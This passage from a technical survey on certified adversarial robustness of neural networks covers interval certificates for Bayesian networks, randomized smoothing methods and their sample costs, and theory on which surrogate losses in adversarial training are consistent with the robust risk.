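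In one test, Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions. They reported that more than 98% of the posterior was safe in 74.0% of the regions, and less than 5% was safe in 20.6%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their description of the method, which used five boxes extending 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the sampled weights, in a posterior with independent Gaussian weights. Such an interval holds at most 98.76% of the probability for one weight. For just 1,000 weights, a box holds at most 0.9876¹⁰⁰⁰ of the probability, or about four millionths, so five boxes could not add up to 98%.

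The same calculation shows why the method is difficult to scale. For a Gaussian posterior over 471,000 parameters, a single box that holds even half of the probability must extend about 4.8 standard deviations either side of each parameter's mean, and the output must remain safe for every combination of values in the box. Wicker and colleagues also certified a convolutional network of this size, which distinguishes two kinds of traffic sign, but they obtained useful certificates only together with a form of adversarial training. For one image of a speed-limit sign, the correct class had a probability of at least 0.81 under every change of up to 2/255.

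With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the posterior is a finite list of weight samples, so each box shrinks to a point and the certificate covers an average of deterministic networks. In the collision-avoidance test, each bound took 0.07 seconds to compute, compared with 0.54 seconds for variational inference. The networks trained this way also had higher certified probabilities on average, which Wicker and colleagues took as support for earlier reports that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes networks more robust. However, Feng and colleagues found no such advantage on MNIST at the standard budget.

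## Obtaining a certificate from noise

Wicker and colleagues had to pass intervals through every layer to certify a prediction. Adding the noise to the input instead of the weights lets us certify a prediction without knowing the layers.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.5, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ of Euclidean length 0.5 to an image x. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ then follow two overlapping Gaussian distributions whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The probability of any event differs between these distributions by at most their total variation distance, 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1 ≈ 0.38. For any network, this bound applies to the event that the network labels the noisy image "cat". If the network labels 95% of the noisy copies of x "cat", it must also label at least 56% of the noisy copies of x + δ "cat", so "cat" remains the most frequent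 label.

This argument gives valid but small radii. Even if the network labels every noisy copy of x a cat, it certifies nothing beyond 1.35σ.

### From differential privacy to the tight radius

The first certificate of this kind came from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing any single record. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds enough noise that for any two images x and x′ within distance r, and any set S of outputs,

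P(output for x is in S) ≤ eᵃ · P(output for x′ is in S) + b,

where a and b are constants. The same inequality holds for average class scores, if each score lies between 0 and 1. Let p_A be the average score of the top class at x, and p_B the highest average among the others.

1. At x′, the top class has an average score of at least (p_A − b)/eᵃ.
2. Every other class has an average score of at most eᵃp_B + b.
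3. The top class therefore stays ahead if p_A > e²ᵃp_B + (1 + eᵃ)b.

For Gaussian noise, the standard formula gives a radius of r = aσ/√(2 ln(1.25/b)), where a is at most 1. If p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the best choice of a and b gives a radius of 0.55σ. The total variation argument gives 1.32σ for the same p_A and p_B, because the standard formula requires more noise than necessary. PixelDP certified 60% of images at a radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 9.2 points on CIFAR-10.

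Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, extended the argument to a large family of noise distributions. They measured the difference between two distributions by the Rényi divergence. For densities p and q and an order λ above 1, this is

D = (1/(λ − 1)) log E_q[ (p/q)^λ ],

where E_q is the average over draws from q. As λ approaches 1, D approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an attack can move the values that receive the noise by at most s in the Euclidean norm, Gaussian noise keeps D at or below λs²/(2σ²).

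Their theorem covers the exponential family, which includes most common noise distributions. It bounds D in terms of how quickly the log-density can change. For Laplace noise of scale c, the log-density has slope 1/c or −1/c in each coordinate, so D is at most s/c if the attack's absolute changes to the coordinates add up to at most s. By the data-processing inequality, no later computation can increase D, so the bound also holds for the network's output.

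For Gaussian noise with s = σ, the limit λ = 1 gives D ≤ 0.5. Pinot and colleagues' conversion turns this into a total variation distance of at most 0.49; the exact distance is 0.38. Their result applies to a different classifier, which draws noise once per prediction. It bounds how far the distribution of labels can move but doesn't certify any one label. They tested such a network on CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.5 for pixel values between −1 and 1. It was 58.7% accurate under 20-step PGD with 80 noise draws per step, compared with 45.6% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They acknowledge that many more draws would make the noisy network look less robust.

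Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that label frequencies alone can justify. Call the network that receives the noisy images the base classifier. Suppose it returns class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits these probabilities.

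1. Fix a change δ of length r. Among all base classifiers that return A with probability p_A around x, find the one that returns A least often around x + δ.
2. At a noisy image z, divide the density of the noise around x + δ by its density around x. This ratio increases with (z − x)·δ and depends on nothing else.
3. The worst classifier returns A where the ratio is lowest, by the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. Its decision boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to δ.
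4. This boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ, and is r closer to x + δ. The probability of A around x + δ is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
5. By the same argument, a rival's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
6. A stays ahead as long as r is below R.

With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 2.33σ, more than four times PixelDP's. No proof can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary can have the same probabilities at x and change its label just beyond this radius.

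*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof by showing that if p(x) is the probability of any class under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing thus gives any network a known Lipschitz constant without the special layers that a 1-Lipschitz network needs.

### Noise at a hidden layer

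Noise can also be added to a layer's activations. The certificate then covers changes to those activations. Extending it to the input requires a bound on the Lipschitz constant (sensitivity) Δ of the earlier layers. A radius of R at the noisy layer guarantees a radius of R/Δ at the input.

Without a limit on the sensitivity Δ, training can make the noise irrelevant. If the layers before the noise multiply their output by 100 and the next layer divides by 100, the network's output without noise is unchanged, but the noise has a hundredth of its effect. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that unconstrained training increases Δ this way, so they hold it at 1 by rescaling the weights or by applying the correction from Parseval networks after each update. That correction is approximate, so a strict certificate also requires a bound on the spectral norm of the final weights.

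The layers after the noise need no Lipschitz limit, but no skip connection may carry noise-free values past the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early, because the product of many layers' Lipschitz constants quickly becomes too large. For ImageNet, they added it inside a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of a pretrained classifier. Later work mostly adds the noise to the image itself, where Δ = 1.

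### Sampling and certifying

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Train the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Run it on 100 noisy copies of the test image and select the most frequent label.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the selected label appears.
4. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's probability, with a method that fails with probability at most α = 0.001.
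5. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Line 3 uses new copies because the winning label may have won partly by luck, and reusing the first copies would bias its count upwards. The radius in line 5 assumes that a single rival label has all the remaining probability, so p_B = 1 − p.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies get the same label. If the label's true probability is q, this happens with probability q¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.001 whenever q is below 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. This value is therefore the lower bound on q. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81, the radius is 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9.

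With 100,000 copies and these settings, no image can get a radius larger than about 1.9. The maximum is 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 1.23 with 1,000, while a radius of 2 would take about 218,000. If even 1% of the 100,000 copies get another label, the radius drops to about 1.15.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds because it used just 100 noisy copies of the image. At σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force frequent abstentions by using a change slightly shorter than the certified radius to make the two leading labels almost equally common.

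Hu and colleagues object that even a failure rate of 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more samples. When all the labels agree, however, lowering the failure rate α from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of samples restores it. The certificate still has some chance of being wrong, whereas a Lipschitz network's certificate is deterministic.

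### Training the base classifier

The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so a typical noise draw at σ = 0.5 has length 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. Images with this much noise are unlike anything in a clean training set. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy was close to zero.

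Salman and colleagues went further and trained against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Let F_y(z) be the probability that the network gives to the correct class y at the noisy image z. For each training image, the attack looks for an x′ within the budget that maximises

−log( average of F_y(x′ + noise) ).

The average over noise draws has to be inside the logarithm. Suppose one change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on one noise draw and 0.0001 on another, and a second change gives it 0.30 on both. The first change has the higher average loss, 4.6 against 1.2. But the second does more harm to the smoothed classifier, because its average probability for the correct class is 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the first.

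At each update, they draw between one and eight noise samples per image, run PGD or a similar attack on this loss, and train the network on the altered image with the same noise samples added. The method therefore keeps the worst-case search and requires more computation, since every attack step runs the network once for each noise sample. The certificate still comes from sampling afterwards, because the attack gives no guarantee. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, and to 63% with additional unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably weaker certificates.

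A denoiser can make it unnecessary to train the classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a pretrained diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many steps, so they can already denoise an image. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure.

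1. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step whose constant c satisfies σ² = (1 − c)/c, and multiply the noisy image by √c to match what the model expects at that step. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, c = 0.8.
3. Denoise the image.
4. Classify the result.

The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier, so the certificate needs no new proof.

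### Variance and the Lipschitz constant

Less variable outputs require fewer samples. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a score with Lipschitz constant L has variance at most σ²L² under Gaussian input noise. Counting labels can lose the benefit of this low variance, because even if the probability of a class varies only between 0.49 and 0.51, the label can still flip from one noisy copy to the next.

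They therefore average class probabilities instead of labels. For each image, they use a separate set of samples to choose how to turn the scores into probabilities, from a smooth softmax to a hard vote. Their confidence bound uses the observed variance. With 10,000 samples, a variance of 0.001 and α = 0.001, it is 0.003 below the average, compared with 0.019 for a bound that ignores the variance. A hard vote is still better if all the labels agree, because its bound is then only 0.0007 below 1.

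The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at several Euclidean radii. Delattre and colleagues ran the diffusion method themselves.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
| Adversarial training, Salman and colleagues | – | 56% | – | – | 28% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% | 36.0% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
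| The same with averaged probabilities, Delattre and colleagues | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% | 36.0% | 27.4% | 14.3% |

Each figure is for the best noise level at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. The large pretrained models helped most at small radii. At radius 2, the adversarially trained network from 2019 is still slightly ahead. The methods in the last two rows are at some disadvantage at that radius because they used 10,000 samples per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues.

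At radius 1, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certifies more than twice as many images as the largest LipNeXt model, which certifies 22.4%. However, smoothing runs its networks 10,000 times per image, while LipNeXt runs once.

Smoothing can also be combined with a Lipschitz network. If the probability of a class has Lipschitz constant L before smoothing, its constant afterwards is at most L · erf(1/(2√2 Lσ)), where erf is the error function. This bound is up to 21% lower than the bound from either method alone. Delattre and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with a small network whose scores had a Lipschitz constant of 5. At radius 0.25, they certified 27.2% of images using the network's own constant, 28.2% using smoothing, and 39.1% using both. To isolate the effect, they computed all three certificates by dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant instead of using the tight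 Gaussian radius. LipNeXt certifies 59.2% at a slightly larger radius, so the combination has not yet outperformed the best Lipschitz networks.

Setting p_B = 1 − p_A also reduces the certified radius. If p_A = 0.4 and the runner-up class has probability 0.1, the full formula gives a certified radius of 0.51σ, while the simplified one gives none. But the full formula requires simultaneous bounds on all the classes, so on ImageNet each bound may fail with probability at most α/1000. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) merges the rarely predicted classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five bounds, so each can be tighter.

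They also estimated how training with noise changes a network's local Lipschitz constant. For a ResNet-110, the estimate fell from 235 without noise to 19 with σ = 0.5 and 3.8 with σ = 1, while the product of the layers' constants stayed above a billion. The estimates come from a gradient search that can miss the steepest point, so the larger radii calculated from them are not certificates, as they point out.

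*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a locally linear model of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports 76–81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 3, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. These accuracies are estimates unless the linear model's error is bounded, because the model can overstate the radius. In the earlier one-dimensional example, linearising the score at u = 0 gives a radius of 2, but with σ = 1 the smoothed classifier changes its label at about 1.08.

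### Noise that depends on the image

The best noise level varies from image to image. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise, which causes more errors. Simply choosing σ for each image would break the proof, which compares x and x + δ under the same noise. If the attack can also change σ, the label frequencies at x no longer bound those at x + δ.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that σ can vary between inputs as long as it is constant within the certified radius around each one. Inside that region, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so Salman and colleagues' argument applies. The method certifies the choice of σ by smoothing that choice as well.

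1. A smoothed estimator, whose classes are a few possible noise levels, selects σ and certifies that its choice is constant within a radius R₁.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses this σ to label the image and certifies the label within a radius R₂.
3. The method returns the label and the smaller radius. Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, so the total is at most α.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues calculate an approximate radius for every training image at each noise level, using only 100 samples. The estimator learns to favour the levels with larger radii. They then fine-tune the image classifier at the levels the estimator selects.

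The next table shows their ImageNet results with diffusion denoisers. Multiscale, by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin, is an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn.

| Noise level | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
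| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better still. That fixed level drops to zero at radius 2 because, with 10,000 samples, it cannot certify a radius above 1.6. Dual smoothing certifies some images there, though fewer than a fixed σ of 1.0. Its advantage is using one classifier for the whole range. On CIFAR-10, it beat every fixed level at radius 2 (6.7% compared with 4.9%) but lost at 0.5 (45.3% compared with 57.0%). The fixed classifiers had no fine-tuning, which favours dual smoothing in these comparisons. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a fixed level.

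*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) varies the amount of noise between pixels. If the noise on pixel i is sᵢ times the usual amount, the certificate covers every perturbation δ for which the vector of values δᵢ/sᵢ has length at most R. This region is an ellipsoid, and the largest ball inside it has radius R times the smallest sᵢ. Adding noise to unimportant pixels therefore enlarges the certified region but not the Euclidean radius. When a network sets the values sᵢ separately for each image, the certificate holds only if they stay constant throughout the region.

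### The price in accuracy and the maximum norm

Larger radii require more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Diffusion denoisers raise these figures but do not remove the trade-off, since accuracy still fell from 74.4% at σ = 0.5 to 56.0% at σ = 1.0.

Gaussian smoothing also gives weak certificates in the maximum norm. A change of up to ε in each of d coordinates can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a Euclidean radius of R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d. On ImageNet, √d is 388, and the worked example's largest possible radius of 1.9 becomes about 1.25/255. The standard budget of 4/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 6.1, and so a σ of at least 1.6 with 100,000 samples. The tightness result of Cohen and colleagues shows that label frequencies alone cannot give a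 better conversion.

On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, the standard budget of 8/255 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 25% of images at a radius of 1.75. That is a third of the empirical robust accuracy of the best network in Bunzel's list, which has no certificates.

Higher resolution does not necessarily make the problem worse, because larger versions of the same image tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Doubling the height and width doubles √d, but averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise's standard deviation, so σ can double too.

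Switching to noise designed for the maximum norm does not easily solve the problem. Hong and colleagues list a distribution whose density falls exponentially with the largest change to any coordinate, and whose radius formula does not contain d. However, a typical draw changes some coordinate by about d times the scale parameter, so the scale has to shrink as d grows. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per colour value on ImageNet and the same bound of 0.99993, the radius would be about 0.013/255, roughly a hundredth of the radius guaranteed with Gaussian noise.

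## Which surrogate losses lead to the lowest robust risk

Adversarial training lowers a surrogate loss on attacked images in the hope that the robust risk will fall too. For two-class problems, theorists now know fairly precisely when this works. It depends on the shape of the loss, the data, and the set of classifiers considered.

Call the classes +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the network's score. The classifier predicts +1 if the score is above zero and −1 otherwise. A margin loss φ depends only on y f(x), the score multiplied by the correct label y. Two convex examples are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is the cross-entropy for two classes. The worst-case surrogate risk is

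R_φ(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(y f(x + δ)) ].

For both losses, the change δ that raises the loss most also lowers y f(x + δ) most, so an exact search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Robey and colleagues described a mismatch in which the change with the highest cross-entropy leaves the input correctly classified, but this can happen only with at least three classes.

### Calibration and consistency

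Suppose that the label at input x is +1 with probability η. The average loss at x is then

C(x, η, f) = η · loss(x, +1, f) + (1 − η) · loss(x, −1, f).

Write C_sur for this average under the surrogate loss and C_tar for the average under the target loss, such as the robust 0-1 loss. The surrogate is calibrated if, for every x, every η and every sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, …,

C_sur(x, η, f_n) → inf C_sur(x, η, f) implies C_tar(x, η, f_n) → inf C_tar(x, η, f),

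where inf is the lowest value that any f can reach or approach. It is consistent if the same holds for the risks, which average over all inputs. For every distribution of inputs and labels,

R_sur(f_n) → inf R_sur(f) implies R_tar(f_n) → inf R_tar(f).

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, point out that calibration is the special case of consistency where the data have a single input that can carry either label, so every consistent loss is calibrated.

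In ordinary classification the converse also holds, provided that f can be any function. The ordinary loss at x depends only on f(x), and the score at each input can be chosen independently, so minimising the whole risk is the same as minimising the average loss separately at each input. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe showed in 2006 that a convex margin loss passes this test exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. For example, at an input with η = 0.7, the average hinge loss is 1 − 0.4α for scores α between −1 and 1 and rises beyond 1, so the best score is 1, which has the right sign.

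At η = ½, the average hinge loss is 1 for every score between −1 and 1. This does no harm in ordinary classification, because either prediction is wrong half the time. Under adversarial attack, it causes most of the problems described below.

### Why neighbouring inputs matter

The robust loss at x depends on the scores f gives throughout the ball of radius ε around x, and the balls around different inputs can overlap. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, 1.5ε apart, one always labelled +1 and the other always −1. Either input alone can have a worst-case loss of zero, since f can give the right score throughout its ball. But whatever label the classifier gives a point that lies in both balls, an attack on one of the two inputs succeeds, so the robust risk is at least one half.

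Calibration ignores this conflict. Meunier and colleagues proved that the lowest worst-case loss at a single input equals the lowest loss there without an attack, because f can be constant on the ball around that input. The average of these minima over all inputs may be lower than any one classifier can achieve, so a loss's behavior near the minima does not determine its behavior near the lowest achievable risk.

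### The ball counterexample

Training on the hinge loss can fail even with an exact attack. Suppose, for example, that both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed over the ball of radius ε around the origin, so the input gives no information about the label. Let the score f_n be −1/n at the centre and +1/n everywhere else.

1. Every input is within ε of the centre. If the label is +1, the attack moves the input there, where the score is −1/n and the hinge loss is 1 + 1/n.
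2. Every input is also at or near a point other than the centre. If the label is −1, the attack uses such a point, where the score is +1/n and the hinge loss is again 1 + 1/n.
3. The worst-case hinge risk is therefore 1 + 1/n, which tends to 1 as n grows.
4. No score can do better than 1. At η = ½ the average hinge loss is at least 1 even without an attack.
5. The attack produces a wrong label for every input and either label, so the robust risk is 1 for every n.
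6. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust risk of ½, the lowest possible.

Along the sequence, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum while the robust risk stays at its maximum. This happens because the hinge loss depends on how far the score falls on the wrong side of zero, which shrinks as n grows, while the robust risk depends only on whether the sign changes. The logistic loss fails in the same way, with a limit of log 2 instead of 1.

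The continuous score (1/n) · min(1, 4‖x‖/ε − 1) gives the same risks as the score with a jump at the centre, because an allowed perturbation can move any input either to the centre or to a point at least ε/2 away from it. Its Lipschitz constant, 4/(nε), also tends to zero.

Frank gives the example with this ball in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) and calls the distribution fairly atypical. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed give an earlier version, adapted from Meunier and colleagues, in which the budget equals the ball's diameter.

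### Linear classifiers and a correction

Bao and colleagues began with linear classifiers f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1 and the inputs have length at most 1. A score between −ε and ε then counts as an error whichever label is correct. A calibrated loss must penalize such scores more than the best score outside this range.

No convex loss leads to the lowest robust risk at every η. At η = ½, the average loss is ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which is convex and symmetric around zero, so its minimum is at α = 0, in the middle of the band.

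Bounded losses can be calibrated if they are shifted. The sigmoid loss φ(α) = 1/(1 + exp(α)), where α = y f(x), is not calibrated because φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α. Replacing α with α − β makes it calibrated for any β > 0. The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at α = −1 to 0 at α = 1, needs a shift β between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

The 2020 version of the paper contained two errors. Its definition of calibration compared the loss at x with the lowest loss across all inputs, instead of the lowest loss at x. It also stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) disproved that statement in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and their doubts about the simulations led Bao and colleagues to write a corrigendum. The result on convex losses still holds after the correction, but the range of permitted shifts for the ramp loss, originally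 anything between 0 and 2, is much narrower.

The corrigendum also reports a test on MNIST of linear classifiers that distinguish 0 from each of the other nine digits, with ε = 0.1. The logistic loss did badly, with robust errors of 26–32%. But the shifted sigmoid, which is calibrated, had a higher robust error than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs. The shifted ramp loss beat the hinge loss on six pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Calibration cannot explain its success, because its shift of 0.5 lies outside the corrected range of 0.9 to 1.1.

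### Calibrated but not consistent

Awasthi and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, no continuous margin loss is consistent for every distribution. Taking the worst case over the ball does not help, because for a linear score with weights of length 1, it only replaces φ(y f(x)) with φ(y f(x) − ε), which is another continuous margin loss.

In one experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, the inputs are uniform on a circle of radius 1 and ε is √2/2, so a classifier is robust only at inputs within 45 degrees of w or −w. Inputs in the right half of the circle are labeled +1, and those in the lower left quarter are labeled −1. In the upper left quarter, 25% of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1. The lowest robust risk is 0.50, with w at 45 degrees, because the classifier is then robustly correct on the upper right and lower left quarters and not robust anywhere in the noisy quarter. The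 hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses all led to a w at about 8 degrees, with a robust risk of about 0.526 where they reported it. The difference in risk is small, but more data would not remove it.

In another experiment, the classes were far enough apart for a linear classifier to achieve zero robust risk at ε = 0.1. Minimising the same four losses gave classifiers with a very different direction and robust risks of 7–8%. Minimising a ramp-shaped loss that could reach zero within the linear class gave a classifier with zero robust risk. Awasthi and colleagues proved more generally that, if the lowest robust risk is zero, a calibrated loss is consistent provided that some classifier in the allowed class also minimises the surrogate risk over all functions.

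They also showed that worst-case convex losses, the kind used in adversarial training, are not calibrated for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Meunier and colleagues objected to the target loss in both papers, which counts a score of zero as an error for both labels. With that convention, convex losses fail even without an attack. At a single input with η = ½, a score of zero minimises every convex loss but always counts as wrong, while any other score is wrong half of the time. The objection changes little for linear classifiers, since an attack can push a score near zero to either side, but it matters for general functions, because a score of zero throughout the ball is a constant prediction.

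Meunier and colleagues therefore assigned a score of zero to class +1 and allowed f to be any measurable function, which excludes no function used in practice. They proved that a continuous loss can be calibrated under attack only if it is calibrated in ordinary classification and α = 0 does not minimise ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). These conditions are also sufficient for losses that never increase and that strictly decrease near zero. Convex losses are still not calibrated under attack, and since consistency requires calibration, no convex loss is consistent for all distributions. The shifted sigmoid loss is calibrated, and they conjectured that it and similar losses are also consistent, but could not prove it.

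### The condition at even odds

Frank and Niles-Weed settled the conjecture. They considered continuous, non-negative losses that never increase and that tend to zero for large positive margins. Let C_min(½) be the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) over all scores α. Then the worst-case surrogate risk is consistent, for every distribution and with f free to be any measurable function, if and only if

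C_min(½) < φ(0).

When the two labels are equally likely, committing to one must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. The next table applies this condition to five losses. The ρ-margin loss is a ramp that equals 1 when y f(x) is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 at y f(x) = ρ.

| Loss | φ(0) | C_min(½) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
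| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid, shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

For the ρ-margin loss, the score α = ρ gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½. In the ball example, every f_n has a worst-case risk of 1 under this loss, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of ½. Sequences like f_n therefore stay at least ½ above the minimum risk, and training on this loss would move away from them.

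The proof treats the problem as a game in which the attacker moves first. The attacker shifts every input by at most ε, without seeing the classifier, to make the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible. Moving first does not disadvantage the attacker, because the lowest worst-case risk equals the lowest ordinary risk on the shifted data. A sequence f_n that minimises R_φ must therefore also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the shifted data. As n grows, the shift must also raise the surrogate loss φ almost as much as the best attack on f_n does.

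Frank and Niles-Weed show that f_n minimises the robust risk if both statements also hold for the 0-1 loss. Ordinary consistency is enough to carry over the statement about minimising the risk. The statement about the attack is harder to carry over because the 0-1 loss jumps at zero. A tiny further change in the score can therefore turn a correct label into an error. The condition C_min(½) < φ(0) removes this difficulty by keeping the best scores at least a fixed distance from zero for every η (a distance of ρ for the ρ-margin loss).

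The ρ-margin loss also has a simple quantitative guarantee. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and its lowest worst-case risk equals the lowest robust risk. Subtracting this common minimum gives

R(f) − inf R ≤ R_φ(f) − inf R_φ.

If training brings the surrogate risk within 0.02 of its minimum, the robust risk is also within 0.02 of its own.

This does not contradict Awasthi and colleagues, who found no consistent continuous loss for linear classifiers, because Frank and Niles-Weed allowed f to be any measurable function. The functions that a fixed-size network can represent fall between these two classes, so neither theorem covers them exactly. The ρ-margin loss is also hard to optimise because, like the 0-1 loss it replaces, it is flat wherever the predicted label is wrong, so misclassified images contribute no gradient.

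### When a convex loss is good enough

The negative results show only that a convex loss fails for at least one distribution. Several results describe data on which it works.

The easiest case is a lowest robust risk of zero, as when the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues proved that every loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification is then consistent under attack. Frank's 2025 paper adds a bound. An attack succeeds only if it brings the score to zero or beyond, where the loss is at least φ(0), so

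R(f) ≤ R_φ(f)/φ(0).

With the logistic loss, for example, an average worst-case loss of 0.05 means a robust risk of at most 0.05/0.693, or 7.2%.

Bao and colleagues' corrigendum allows noisy labels, but requires η to stay at least a fixed distance from ½ at every input (Massart's noise condition). For linear classifiers, this condition makes the hinge loss calibrated however small the distance is. For the logistic loss to be calibrated, its best score, log(η/(1 − η)), must also exceed ε when +1 is the likelier label. At ε = 0.5, the likelier label must therefore have a probability above 0.62. These results establish calibration, which does not guarantee consistency for linear classifiers.

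#### Uniqueness of the best robust classifier

For data with a probability density, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack if and only if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust risk, and there may be several. Two of them, which label the sets of inputs A and B as +1, are equivalent if every classifier whose +1 set contains the overlap of A and B and lies within their union also has the lowest robust risk.

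The ball example fails the test. Labelling everything +1 and labelling everything −1 both give the lowest robust risk, ½. The classifier that labels only the centre −1 lies between these two, but its robust risk is 1.

The attack budget ε can determine which surrogate loss leads to the lowest robust risk. For example, suppose that two equally common classes are normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The best attack moves each class towards the other by ε.

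- If ε is below 1, the shifted means are still apart, and the classes are equally likely only at the single point 0. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in Frank's sense, so the hinge and logistic losses are consistent.
- If ε = 1, the shifted classes coincide, and every input is equally likely to belong to either. Predicting one label everywhere is now optimal, with a robust risk of ½. A score of 1/n at the point 1 and −1/n elsewhere still drives the worst-case hinge risk to its minimum, but its robust risk stays at 0.58.

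For two normal distributions with equal variances, convex losses are consistent exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. If the means are equal and the variances differ, convex losses are consistent for every ε.

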